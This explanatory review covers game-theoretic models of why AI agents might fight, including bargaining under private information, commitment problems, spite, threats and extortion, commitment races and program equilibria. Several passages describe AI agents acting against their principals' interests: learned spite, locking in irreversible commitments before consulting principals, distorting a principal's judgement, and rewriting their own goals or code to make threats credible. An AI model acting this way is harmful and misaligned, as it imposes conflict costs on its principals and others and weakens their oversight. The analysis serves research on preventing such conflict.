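Raising the cost of a fight today from 0.2 to 0.35 deters B, but raising the cost of a fight next month from 0.2 to 0.3 makes B fight after all, because A could use that higher cost to offer B less. The same calculation applies to preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival it expects to grow stronger.

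In the first row, A could keep B out of court by giving it all of this month's racks and a little over 20 percent of next month's. A would prefer this deal because it would keep almost 0.8, whereas going to court now would bring it 0.6 minus its own costs. But B knows that by next month A will need to offer only 10 percent to avoid a fight, so the agreement would work only if A could commit to the larger share in advance.

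The example depends on A making next month's offer. If they instead settled at the midpoint of the bargaining range, and a fight next month would cost them the same amount, B could expect 0.3 of next month's racks. Waiting would then be worth 1.3 to B, so B would wait in all three cases. A higher cost of fighting next month encourages B to fight now only if it weakens B's position in the later talks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to states and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

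### Miscoordination

Agents can also fight when they have no private information about costs or strength and could have made a binding agreement. In the Chicken version of the data-centre dispute, suppose each agent thinks the other is 40 percent likely to insist on 80 racks. Each then expects $44,000 on average from insisting and $38,000 from yielding. Insisting is the better choice given that belief, so both insist and their companies end up in court. They fight because each agent underestimated how likely the other was to insist.

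Fearon's explanations leave out this possibility because he assumed that states would reach an efficient equilibrium whenever one existed. Clifton and colleagues assume only that each agent acts on its own beliefs, which may not match the other's plans. Being able to make binding commitments does not solve the problem, because each agent may commit to a demand before learning what the other has done.

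### Whether the list is complete

Clifton and colleagues use a 2010 theorem by Adam Kalai and colleagues to show that their list is nearly complete. The theorem covers parties that know everything relevant about the dispute, can draw lots together, and can make conditional commitments, which depend on what the other side commits to. For such parties, any efficient outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself alone can be an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the parties must lack information, the power to commit, or a way to draw lots over something they cannot divide. If an efficient equilibrium exists and they fight anyway, they have failed to coordinate on it.

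Clifton and colleagues admit two exceptions that they consider unlikely. Two agents might settle into a bad equilibrium even though both know of a better one. An agent might also refuse to cooperate because it fears that the other punishes agents that cooperate.

The list is complete partly because miscoordination covers almost any case in which rational agents could have reached a good equilibrium but misjudged each other. Other lists divide the causes differently. For example, *The Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) includes at least four, among them indivisible stakes and the costs of peace. Peace can be expensive if both sides must stay armed to deter each other, and a war that ends the rivalry might then cost less. This could count as a commitment problem, since two sides that could bind themselves to disarm would avoid both the arms spending and the war.

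A more serious limitation is that the list assumes rationality, so it does not cover an AI system that fights because of a software fault, a misread message or the inconsistent preferences that Clifton warned of in an earlier research agenda. The list also does not predict which disputes will end in a fight. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the clinical trial example, someone who knew everything the studio's agent knew could say only that the odds of going to court were even.

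### Spite and other conflict-seeking preferences

So far, the agents have cared only about what they get and what fighting costs them. A spiteful agent also values its opponent's losses. Suppose agents A and B have even odds of winning, fighting costs each of them 0.2, and each counts a loss to the other as half as good as an equal gain to itself. Without spite, both would accept any share for A between 0.3 and 0.7. With spite, the range narrows to between about 0.43 and 0.57. If each valued the other's loss as much as its own gain, both would accept only an even split.

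A narrower range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting makes conflict more likely when the sides also have private information or cannot make binding agreements. Clifton and colleagues describe other preferences that narrow this range, such as a taste for risk. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two such agents that wanted different settlements would fight as though they had made incompatible commitments. Clifton and colleagues think extreme versions of these preferences, in which an agent loses nothing by its own standards when it fights, are unlikely.

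Spite can benefit the agent that has it. If only A in the example is spiteful, and B knows this, the bargaining range runs from 0.43 to 0.7, and its midpoint gives A about 0.57 instead of 0.5. Training that rewards agents for the deals they reach could therefore favour spite, if their opponents can recognise it and usually give way.

Training that ranks agents against each other may favour spite more directly. Suppose two agents would each score 10, but one can give up 1 point to reduce the other's score by 3. It then wins by 9 to 7, although their combined score falls from 20 to 16. If developers keep only the higher scorer, they select the agent that did the damage. Evolutionary biologists and game theorists have used similar reasoning to explain how spite could evolve in animals. In one bargaining model, Abreu and Sethi (2003) found that a group of inflexible agents could survive alongside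 more rational ones if being rational carried a penalty.

AI systems might also learn spite from people by mistake. Negotiators often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, even when both could gain. An AI system trained on their choices might conclude that the negotiators want the other side to lose. Clifton and colleagues suggest finding and removing training environments that reward spite, provided this does not make the agents less competitive. Developers could do this without knowing exactly what goals an AI system was learning, so it might help even if they failed to give the system the goals they intended.

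### Whether more capable AI systems would avoid conflict

Highly capable AI systems might avoid some of these conflicts by letting opponents inspect copies of them, or by jointly building a successor whose only goal is to carry out a treaty. In the two-month example, this successor could take control of the racks and give B its promised share after A's position improved.

Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why the abilities to inspect each other and design trustworthy successors might not be enough to keep AI systems from fighting. The systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they have these abilities. Building more transparent successors might also take time and leave them dangerously far behind a rival. Some information may also be too complex to disclose. For example, if the only way to find out how willing a civilisation was to fight was to simulate its behaviour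 in many situations, an opponent might not have enough computing power to do so.

Partial improvements in parties' ability to convince others that they would carry out their threats could increase the total damage, because parties might make threats more often. Clifton and colleagues report that internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this concern. Even perfect transparency and commitment would not rule out miscoordination.

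### Agents that share their principals' aims

Many of these failures look like alignment failures. A spiteful agent whose principal is not spiteful is plainly misaligned. But in the clinical trial example, the studio's owner might have made the same low offer as its agent and accepted the risk of going to court. Clifton and colleagues focus mainly on conflicts that no principal would have approved after careful thought.

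An aligned agent might start a conflict because it bargains badly or misunderstands its principal. For example, the studio's owner might value its partnership with the drug company far more than a month of computing, but never have told the agent. The agent could ask before going to court. The owner would therefore end up in a conflict it would reject only if the agent made a mistake and consultation failed to correct it.

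Consulting the principal could fail because the dispute moves too fast, or because the agent has already made a commitment that nobody can undo. A catastrophe might leave the principal unable to respond. The agent's advice could also have distorted the principal's judgement over time, so that the principal approves a decision it would once have rejected.

Leaving these problems for aligned AI systems to solve is risky because the systems might make irreversible decisions before they finish. Clifton and colleagues therefore want early systems to start with bargaining habits sound enough to avoid locking in a disastrous commitment. They propose a manual for the systems' overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage.

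## Whether worse conflict makes fighting rarer, and which agreements pay

Two sides may risk a fight even if it would ruin both. A worse conflict gives each side more reason to settle, but also a reason to demand more, because the other side is willing to concede more to avoid it. Which effect is stronger depends on whose losses from fighting grow and what each side knows about the other's losses.

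### The best demand when the other side's cost is unknown

The drug company in the clinical trial example had one of two possible costs, but the same reasoning works when its cost could be anything within a range. Suppose A and B again dispute a prize worth 1, and both know that A would win a fight with probability *p*. Fighting costs A *cA*. B's cost, *cB*, is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to *C*, and only B knows it. A makes one final demand, *x*, which B either accepts or fights.

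B keeps 1 − *x* if it accepts and expects 1 − *p* − *cB* if it fights, so it fights whenever *cB* is below *x* − *p*. Let *m* be *x* − *p*, the amount by which A's demand exceeds its chance of winning. B then fights with probability *m*/*C*, and A can expect

(1 − *m*/*C*)(*p* + *m*) + (*m*/*C*)(*p* − *cA*) = *p* + *m*(*C* − *cA*)/*C* − *m*²/*C*.

A higher demand gives A more if B accepts, but makes B less likely to accept. A does best when *m* = (*C* − *cA*)/2, and the probability of a fight is then (*C* − *cA*)/(2*C*).

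Suppose the odds are even, fighting costs A 0.1, and B's cost could be anything up to 0.4. A should demand 0.65. B fights if its cost is below 0.15, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. B's cost averages 0.075 in those fights, so the two sides together can expect to lose 0.375 × 0.175, or about 0.066. The table shows what happens when one or both costs double.

| A's cost | B's highest possible cost | A's demand | Chance of a fight | Expected joint loss |
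|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.066 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 37.5% | 0.131 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 25% | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 43.75% | 0.120 |

Doubling both sides' cost of conflict makes fights twice as damaging but leaves them as common as before, because A raises its demand in step with what B stands to lose. If only A's cost doubles, A becomes more cautious, whereas if only B's cost doubles, A becomes bolder and fights become more common.

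As before, a mediator could prevent all these fights by proposing an even split, but A would get only 0.5 from the split and can expect 0.556 from its own demand. Fearon proved that for a wide range of beliefs about B's cost, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A's own cost is low enough. With the beliefs assumed here, A avoids any risk of war only if its own cost is at least as high as B's highest possible cost. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) quotes Geoffrey Blainey's examples of rulers who seized land believing they could get away with it, such as Frederick the Great, who invaded Silesia in 1740 and met strenuous resistance.

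Once A is demanding the whole prize, higher costs can't raise its demand any further, so they make fights rarer. In the example, A reaches this point when both costs are a little over three times their original level. If both costs are 100 times their original level, a fight costs A ten times what the prize is worth. A still demands everything, because B refuses, and a fight follows, only 1.25 percent of the time. Even so, the expected joint loss is 0.128, nearly twice what it was at the original costs.

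Fighting is still possible because B might have little to lose. B could lose up to 40 times the value of the prize by fighting, but A can't rule out that B would lose less than half the prize's value, in which case B would refuse to give everything up. If A knew that B would lose at least half the prize's value, A would demand everything and B would yield. So the prospect of a terrible conflict can prevent fighting if each side knows that the other would suffer too, though the side that makes the final demand may then take the whole prize.

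### Models that give other patterns

Only A can make a demand in this model, but in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), both sides can. Each holds part of a territory and can make an irrevocable claim to more, at a cost that only it knows. If both sides make a claim, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight.

As conflict becomes more harmful in this model, it first becomes more likely and then less likely. When the harm is low, increasing it makes each side willing to give up more land to avoid conflict, so claims become more profitable. Once each side would rather give up all its land than fight, claims can't become any more profitable, and more harm only discourages them.

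In one example, each side values the half it holds at 0.75 and the other half at 0.25, and conflict costs each side 0.5. Each makes a claim 20 percent of the time, so they fight 4 percent of the time. If conflict instead cost each side 0.2, they would fight 1.7 percent of the time, and if it cost each side 1, they would fight 2 percent of the time. Doubling the cost from 0.5 to 1 halves the number of fights and leaves the expected damage about the same.

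Baliga and Sjöström think the rising part of this pattern may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. The result assumes that the two sides start out alike, meet only once, can't withdraw a claim, and are very unsure how much the other would mind making one. If they meet twice in the same example and care equally about both meetings, neither makes a claim the first time, because a side that lost land would be more aggressive the second time.

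In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007), two countries choose how heavily to arm in each period, see each other's choice, and decide whether to attack. In the basic model, they can't bargain. If the cost of war is low enough, they fight at once, even when evenly matched, to avoid paying for arms in every later period. If it is high enough, both stay unarmed and peace lasts. At costs in between, war breaks out at a random time, possibly after a long peace.

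In one example, the winner captures half the loser's wealth, and each country cares half as much about each period as about the one before. Immediate war is an equilibrium if war costs each country less than an eighth of its resources for one period, and lasting peace without arms is an equilibrium if war costs more than half. This pattern depends on countries paying for arms again every period, which makes peace expensive.

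Costly fighting is possible even without private information. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, modelled two fully informed states that take turns making offers and can fight after each rejection. Fighting brings them only costs, but if they are patient enough, in some equilibria they fight for some time before agreeing. Each keeps fighting because it expects that stopping early would leave it with the worst settlement it could be made to accept. In other equilibria they settle at once, so the model doesn't show how common such wars are.

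Higher costs make more outcomes possible in this model. Suppose each state has half the benefits in dispute, and each can use fighting to hold the other down to 0.1. Very patient states could then fight and eventually settle on any share between 0.3 and 0.7. If each could hold the other down to 0, the range would be 0.25 to 0.75. Slantchev therefore distinguishes a state's ability to bear costs from its ability to impose them. In 1945, Japan's military leaders hoped to inflict enough casualties on an American invasion force to get better terms, though they did not expect to defeat it. In his account, they gave up this plan when the Soviet Union entered the war and the collapse of Japan's army in Manchuria showed how little damage they could do.

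A strong desire for peace can also invite attack. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, treat war as a series of battles in which striking first is an advantage. A state that would make peace soon after a surprise attack can't credibly threaten to fight long enough to make the attack unprofitable. Each battle destroys some of what the states are fighting over, until fighting on is no longer worthwhile and they can settle. By then, each may be worse off than if it had conceded everything at the start.

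Some evidence suggests that higher costs deter fighting. *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War* (Polachek and Xiang, 2010) presents a model with private information in which countries that fight lose the benefits of trade. Larger losses make war less likely in the model, which fits the evidence that trading nations fight less. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer had earlier used game theory to argue against this explanation. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which one side grew stronger between two rounds of bargaining. High fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars under some conditions.

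### What deterrence costs

Even if the threat of a terrible war keeps the peace, the parties may spend heavily to maintain that threat. In the middle range of Jackson and Morelli's model, some countries arm lightly and risk being attacked, while others arm heavily enough to attack them. A third group buys just enough arms to deter the heavily armed, but could not recover the cost of those arms by attacking weaker countries. Without this third group, arming heavily would be so profitable that no country would arm lightly. If heavy arms become more effective against light ones, more countries choose the deterrent level and war becomes rarer, but spending on arms can rise enough to leave the countries no better off.

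In Skaperdas's arming model, two evenly matched sides together spend (1 − *d*)/2 of the prize's value on arms if war would destroy a fraction *d* of it. Suppose they usually settle, but war breaks out with a fixed probability *f*. Raising *d* by 0.1 saves them 0.05 of the prize's value on arms and adds 0.1*f* of it to the destruction they can expect. So if *f* is below one half, they are better off on average when war would be more destructive.

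This result leaves out harm to everyone else and assumes that the chance of war doesn't depend on how destructive it would be. It suggests that an agreement to make war less destructive should limit arms as well, since otherwise the two sides may spend more on arms than they save.

### How much an agreement is worth

Suppose conflict would cause the parties a combined loss of *L*, and an agreement lowers the chance of conflict from *f0* to *f1*. The agreement is worth up to (*f0* − *f1*) × *L* to the parties jointly, minus the cost of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing it.

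An agreement reduces the expected loss from conflict if it lowers the chance of conflict multiplied by the damage each conflict does. If it limits the damage without changing the chance of conflict, it reduces the expected loss by that chance multiplied by the damage avoided. If it halves the damage but makes conflict twice as frequent, the expected loss stays the same.

In the original data-centre dispute, agents that choose at random end up in court one time in four. Going to court leaves the companies $120,000 worse off in total than a deal would, so their expected loss is $30,000. An agreement that lowered the chance of going to court to 10 percent would be worth up to $18,000. The companies could instead agree to rent out the racks at full price during a court case and share the income, so that going to court would cost them only the $20,000 in legal fees. Even if both agents then insisted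 on 80 racks every time, the companies would lose $20,000 per dispute instead of an average of $30,000.

An agreement can also prevent damage that the agents ignore. For example, delaying the clinical trial would cost $400,000, but the drug company's agent would ignore that cost if nobody had told it. Reserving enough computing power to keep the trial running would save the company an average of $100,000 if the chance of going to court stayed at one in four, and it would not make either agent bolder.

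An agreement can produce a joint gain and still leave one party worse off. The other party may then have to compensate it to get its consent.

### Inspection, disclosure, arms limits and damage limits

The table compares several kinds of agreement using the offer model. The mild conflict has the original costs, 0.1 for A and up to 0.4 for B, and the catastrophic conflict has costs 100 times as high. The inspection reveals only whether B's cost is in the upper or lower half of its possible range, while full disclosure reveals the exact cost.

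| Agreement | Mild: chance of a fight | Mild: expected joint loss | Catastrophic: chance of a fight | Catastrophic: expected joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0.066 | 1.25% | 0.128 |
| Inspection | 12.5% | 0.016 | 1.25% | 0.128 |
| Full disclosure | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Halving both sides' costs | 37.5% | 0.033 | 2.5% | 0.131 |

In the mild conflict, inspection is worth 0.05 to the two sides jointly, so they gain from it if it costs less than that to carry out. If it shows that B's cost of fighting is in the upper half of the range, A demands 0.7 and B always accepts. If it shows that the cost is in the lower half, A demands only 0.55 and B fights a quarter of the time.

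In the catastrophic conflict, the same inspection is useless because A demands everything whatever the result. A useful inspection would have to identify the rare opponent that would lose less than half the prize by fighting. A would then demand only half from that opponent and everything from any other, so there would be no fights.

Full disclosure prevents every fight, but B has reason to refuse it. Once A knows B's exact cost, it can demand everything B would give up to avoid a fight. In the mild conflict, B's average payoff falls from 0.378 to 0.3, while A's rises from 0.556 to 0.7. A could compensate B from its gain, or promise in advance not to use the information to demand more. Even the inspection in the table leaves B no better off on average, because all the joint gain goes to A.

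B can't replace inspection with a simple announcement. Fearon proved that if B loses nothing by making an announcement, it leaves the risk of war unchanged whenever A settles on a single demand instead of choosing one at random. In July 1914, Russian officials warned that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A signal that the sender does lose something by sending, such as mobilising troops, is more believable but can itself make war more likely.

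Inspecting military strength may prevent more fights than inspecting costs. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* calculates the average chance of war between two sides, A and B, when every combination of A's cost and A's chance of winning is equally likely. The average is 21 percent if A is unsure only of B's cost, and 34 percent if A is also unsure of B's estimate of its own chance of winning. The second figure assumes that the two sides' estimates of their own chances are unrelated, which exaggerates the disagreement between sides that share any evidence.

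Taylor (*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, 2024) studied a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources before either side knows how strong the rebels will be. The government makes an offer that guarantees peace when uncertainty is low, but offers less and risks war when uncertainty is high. Monitoring that reduces uncertainty, like that in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, is therefore valuable until uncertainty is low enough for the government to choose peace, and adds little after that. If war would destroy more than half the resources, an even split guarantees peace however strong the rebels become, because each side gets more from its half than it would from certain victory, though the government may still prefer to offer less.

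Military information can be dangerous to reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to Japan's better intelligence and its knowledge of its own army. Russia might have offered more if it had known what Japan knew, but it had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army. States also rarely reveal their war plans, because this can make the plans less effective.

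Arms limits save money even if no conflict would have occurred. Suppose a limit saves the two sides 0.02 in total. If a conflict would cost them 0.2, the limit is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of conflict by more than 10 percentage points. If a conflict would cost them 20, an increase of 0.1 percentage points cancels the saving.

Some arms limits can raise the risk of war. In a version of Jackson and Morelli's model with three levels of arms, making the highest level more expensive without making it less effective makes war more likely, because fewer countries choose that deterrent level and more arm lightly. Jackson and Morelli also found that when countries are more likely to have a chance to negotiate a binding settlement, war becomes rarer but more countries arm heavily, partly to extract payments from weaker ones. Up to a certain point, the extra arming cancels the whole benefit.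 Settlement procedures may therefore need to come with arms limits.

Halving the damage halves the expected loss in the mild conflict but slightly increases it in the catastrophic one. In the catastrophic case, the chance of a fight doubles because B is twice as likely to face a loss small enough for it to refuse A's demand. A's loss in each fight falls by half, but B's average loss doesn't fall, since B still fights only when its loss would be less than half the value of the prize. A much larger reduction, from catastrophic damage to the mild level, halves the expected loss even though fights become 30 times as common. Baliga and Sjöström reach a similar conclusion in their model, where a small reduction in a very high cost of conflict makes challenges more likely and a large enough one makes them less likely.

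A damage limit that protects only one side can leave the other worse off. If A built a shield that cut its own cost to zero in the mild conflict, fights would occur half the time. The expected joint loss would fall from 0.066 to 0.05, but B's average payoff would fall from 0.378 to 0.35. Baliga and Sjöström found that when a side's cost of conflict is already low, defences that reduce it further make the opponent less likely to challenge that side. That side therefore has a reason to spend more on defences than the protection alone would justify.

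The timing of a damage limit can also matter. If one side is growing weaker, limiting the damage it would suffer in a later fight could give it less reason to attack early.

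## How threats and binding commitments work

In the bargaining models so far, a party usually fights because it expects a better outcome from fighting than from the deal on offer. But as Schelling pointed out, a party that makes a threat has no incentive to carry it out once the target has refused. The threat works only if the target believes the threatener would carry it out anyway.

### The arithmetic of a threat

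Let *D* be the value of what the threatener demands and *H* the harm it threatens to do. If the target thinks there is a chance *r* that the threatener will carry out the threat, refusing costs the target *rH* on average, while conceding costs *D*. The target does better to concede when

*D* < *rH*.

A target facing a demand for 60 and a threatened harm of 100 should concede if it thinks the threatener is more than 60 percent likely to carry out the threat.

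Carrying out the threat costs the threatener *k*. If the threatener has bound itself to carry out every refused threat, and the target concedes with probability *q*, making the threat pays on average when

*qD* > (1 − *q*)*k*.

If *k* is 20 and *q* is 0.4, the threatener gains an average of 24 from concessions and loses an average of 12 from carrying out threats, for a net gain of 12. The threat is profitable even though most targets refuse, and it would be profitable at any concession rate above 25 percent. The two sides lose a combined 120 each time a threat is carried out, which averages to 72 per threat made, six times the threatener's net gain.

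If carrying out the threat did twice as much harm to both sides, a target would concede once it put the chance of execution above 30 percent instead of 60. But the threatener would need 40 percent of targets to concede, instead of 25 percent, to break even. The threatener would therefore prefer a threat that hurts the target more without hurting itself more. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists a large gap between the two sides' losses among the conditions that favour extortion.

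Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, described the threatener's problem as making a threat plausible enough when carrying it out would harm the threatener. Game theorists often use subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter version of the Nash equilibrium that excludes any plan a party would abandon when the time came. In a single encounter between parties who cannot bind themselves, it excludes every threat that would harm the threatener to carry out.

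Clifton's research agenda gives several reasons why threats may still be credible. A party that threatens many targets can build a reputation for following through. People also punish unfairness at their own expense. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically reject very unequal offers, and AI systems that learned from people might do the same. A threatener can also remove its own option to back down.

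### Deterrence, extortion and refusing to concede

Deterrence uses a threat to stop the target from taking something, while extortion uses one to make the target hand something over. Ellsberg called both coercion, and the arithmetic is the same. Telling them apart requires some agreement about who was entitled to what. The drug company's agent's threat to go to court unless it gets 50 racks is deterrence if the agent is entitled to 50 racks, and extortion if it is not.

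*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a person who will not accept less than $80 out of $100. This person seems close to a blackmailer, but it is hard to say exactly how they differ from someone who holds out for $50, or from a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion and trade have the same payoff structure, because both sides prefer the payment to the alternative. The difference is that onlookers who see a buyer pay well come forward with things to sell, whereas onlookers who see a target concede make more threats.

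A target can try to prevent threats by adopting a policy of never conceding. If the threatener knows about the policy, *q* is zero and it would gain nothing from the threat and lose 20. In the example, a target that always concedes loses 60 to each would-be threatener, while a target that never concedes loses 100 to each threatener that goes ahead anyway. Refusing is therefore the better policy if it prevents more than 40 percent of threats. Hammond and colleagues mention states that refuse to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives to build a reputation that saves more later.

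The policy protects against threateners who would say almost anything. In a problem called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens astronomical harm, but the target thinks the threat is almost certainly empty. If *H* is a quadrillion and *r* is one in a trillion, *rH* is 1,000, so a target that followed the inequality would give up 60. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system might alter its goals to make itself immune to such threats.

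A policy of refusing to give in to threats fails against a threatener that bound itself before learning of the policy, or that doesn't believe it. It also fails if the threatener gains more than it loses by carrying out the threat, for example because doing so frightens other targets. An agent that defines extortion too broadly will refuse reasonable requests and end up in fights it could have avoided by accepting fair terms.

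### Agents that change their own goals

An AI system might make its threats, promises or refusals believable by changing what it wants. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent would usually do this only if it expected the change to serve its current goals, cared how others would treat it, and could let them observe at least part of its goals. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. If one has changed itself so that it would suffer enormously from getting less than $80, it can expect the other to settle for $20. If both have made this change, they can't agree on a split and both get nothing.

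Such changes conflict with a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would not need to change its goals. But where many equally advanced agents compete to survive and can't agree to limit the competition, Miller and colleagues expect the survivors to have nearly the same goals, shaped almost entirely by how those goals affect other agents.

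A series of voluntary goal changes can leave an agent working against its original goal. In one example, an AI system that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks strengthen their alliance by each adopting both goals equally. A powerful third system, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Judged by the goals they now share, the extra thumbtacks that peace would allow outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first system could have prevented this by also binding itself to reject any later change that was worse by its original goal.

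When an agent changes its own goals, other agents may doubt that the change will last, since the agent could hide a mechanism that later restores the old goals. The ability to change also weakens reputation as a source of trust, because an agent that breaks a promise can later visibly rebuild itself as an honest one and so has less to lose.

### Commitment races

In the data-centre game of Chicken, an agent that visibly commits to insisting on 80 racks makes the other yield, and its company gets $80,000 instead of the $35,000 it could expect if both chose at random. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit first, even before it has had time to think the commitment through.

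Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences threaten anyone who might give in, and give in to threats they believe unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When such agents race to commit first, what each one knows matters more than timing, because an earlier commitment does not restrain a rival that makes its own without having heard of it.

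Two AI systems might be dividing 100 units of computing power, which they would split evenly if neither committed to a demand. Each can commit to demanding 60 before seeing whether the other has done the same. If only one commits, the other accepts 40. If both commit, their demands add up to 120, so they fight, and each ends up with 20.

A system that puts the chance of the other committing at *s* expects 60 − 40*s* from committing and 50 − 10*s* from waiting, so committing is better if *s* is below one third. If each system puts the chance at one in four, it expects 50 from committing and 47.5 from waiting. Both therefore commit and end up with 20 each, a case of miscoordination. If a fight would leave both with nothing, committing would be better only if *s* were below one fifth. These two systems would then wait, but two that each put the chance at one in ten would still commit and fight.

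Promising to avoid a fight if demands clash removes the risk that held demands down. If A promises to withdraw and accept whatever B leaves, B can safely demand 60, or even 90. If both promise to fall back on an even split, demanding 60 brings 60 against a system that waits and 50 against one that doesn't, so neither system has any reason to wait. Safe Pareto improvements are a family of proposals for renegotiating after a clash, meant to reduce the damage without rewarding higher demands.

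Clifton's agenda describes a more careful commitment, in which an agent will carry out its threat only if the other agent rejects a particular split. In the data-centre dispute, any split that gives each company more than 35 racks is better for both than what they could expect from choosing at random. If both agents name the same split, neither has to carry out its threat. The method fails if the agents use different bargaining solutions or estimate the payoffs even slightly differently.

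Kokotajlo imagines such a failure on a large scale. Two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

Kokotajlo argues that even systems this capable might not avoid the danger, because the race pushes them to commit early, when they know less than they later will. AI systems may also find it easier than people do to make binding commitments, since they could alter their own code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she could not bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. The argument is weakest where agents meet repeatedly for modest stakes, because a reputation for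 bullying then does an agent more harm than good.

### Agents with different standards of fairness

Agents can clash even when neither is trying to coerce the other. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play together, much as two companies might each train and deploy a negotiator without consulting the other. In one game, each player chooses B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. An agent that maximises the total prefers B, while one that cares most about the worse-off player prefers S.

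Agents trained separately usually cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In games like the one with B and S, they did slightly worse with partners trained to the same standard and much worse with partners trained to a different one.

The researchers also used a grid game in which the two players could collect some coins only by moving onto them together. Always doing this produced the highest total reward but favoured one player. Under a standard that penalised inequality, the less favoured player was therefore expected to sometimes collect coins of its own. The researchers scored each pair from 0 (failed cooperation) to 1 (the best result by at least one of the standards in use). Two agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82. When the second player instead followed a standard that penalised inequality, the score fell to 0.12,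 because some agents treated behaviour that was fair by their partner's standard as cheating and punished it. When the players swapped standards, the score was 0.92, so different standards were not always harmful.

The researchers then built agents that could follow either standard. Before punishing a partner, these agents checked whether it was following the other standard, and if so they chose again at random between the two standards. Making the second player flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. But a flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up following the rigid agent's standard. Developers therefore face the same choice as the two systems demanding 60 units. A flexible agent avoids fights but is easier to exploit, while a rigid agent benefits only if the other side gives way.

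### Programs that read each other

Agents that can read each other's code can make commitments that depend on that code. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Ordinary players both defect and get 1 each. If one player committed unconditionally to cooperate, the other would still do better by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a conditional commitment can solve the problem.

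Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* how players can commit to cooperating by submitting programs that read each other before choosing a move. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players do this, each gets a payoff of 3. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

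Requiring identical text is fragile, since one extra comment in the code would turn cooperation into defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sturdier program called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each can cooperate only after proving that the other will.

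Their argument uses a version of Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. If there were a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The copies can prove this conditional about themselves. Löb's theorem says that whenever a formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true", it can prove the claim itself. So a proof that both cooperate exists, and the copies find it.

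Tennenholtz also proved that any achievable outcome can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure alone. Adam Kalai and colleagues later proved a similar theorem for conditional commitments. In the data-centre game, an agent can always secure 20 racks by yielding, so the equal split and both 80–20 splits are all program equilibria.

So reading code can make a deal binding without settling which deal to make. The studio might submit a program that enforces an 80–20 split with an exact copy of itself and insists against any other program, while the drug company submits a similar program for an equal split. Because the programs differ, both insist, and the companies end up in court.

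### Bargaining before the programs are fixed

Tennenholtz's players each choose a complete program without having seen the other's. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) instead models how AI agents might arrive at their programs over time. The model has two phases, and the second begins once both agents know which single program the other has committed to.

After that moment, the programs bargain by reporting what they demand and what they will do if bargaining fails. They then either settle on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones and take their outside options. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept. Otherwise, it might accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

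Before that moment, an agent can commit to constraints on its future program, open or close channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking further and developing new abilities. Its commitments can be partial. For example, it could rule out accepting less than half and leave everything else open, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor built to reason in a particular way. Partial commitments give it some protection early, without fixing its whole program before it understands the situation.

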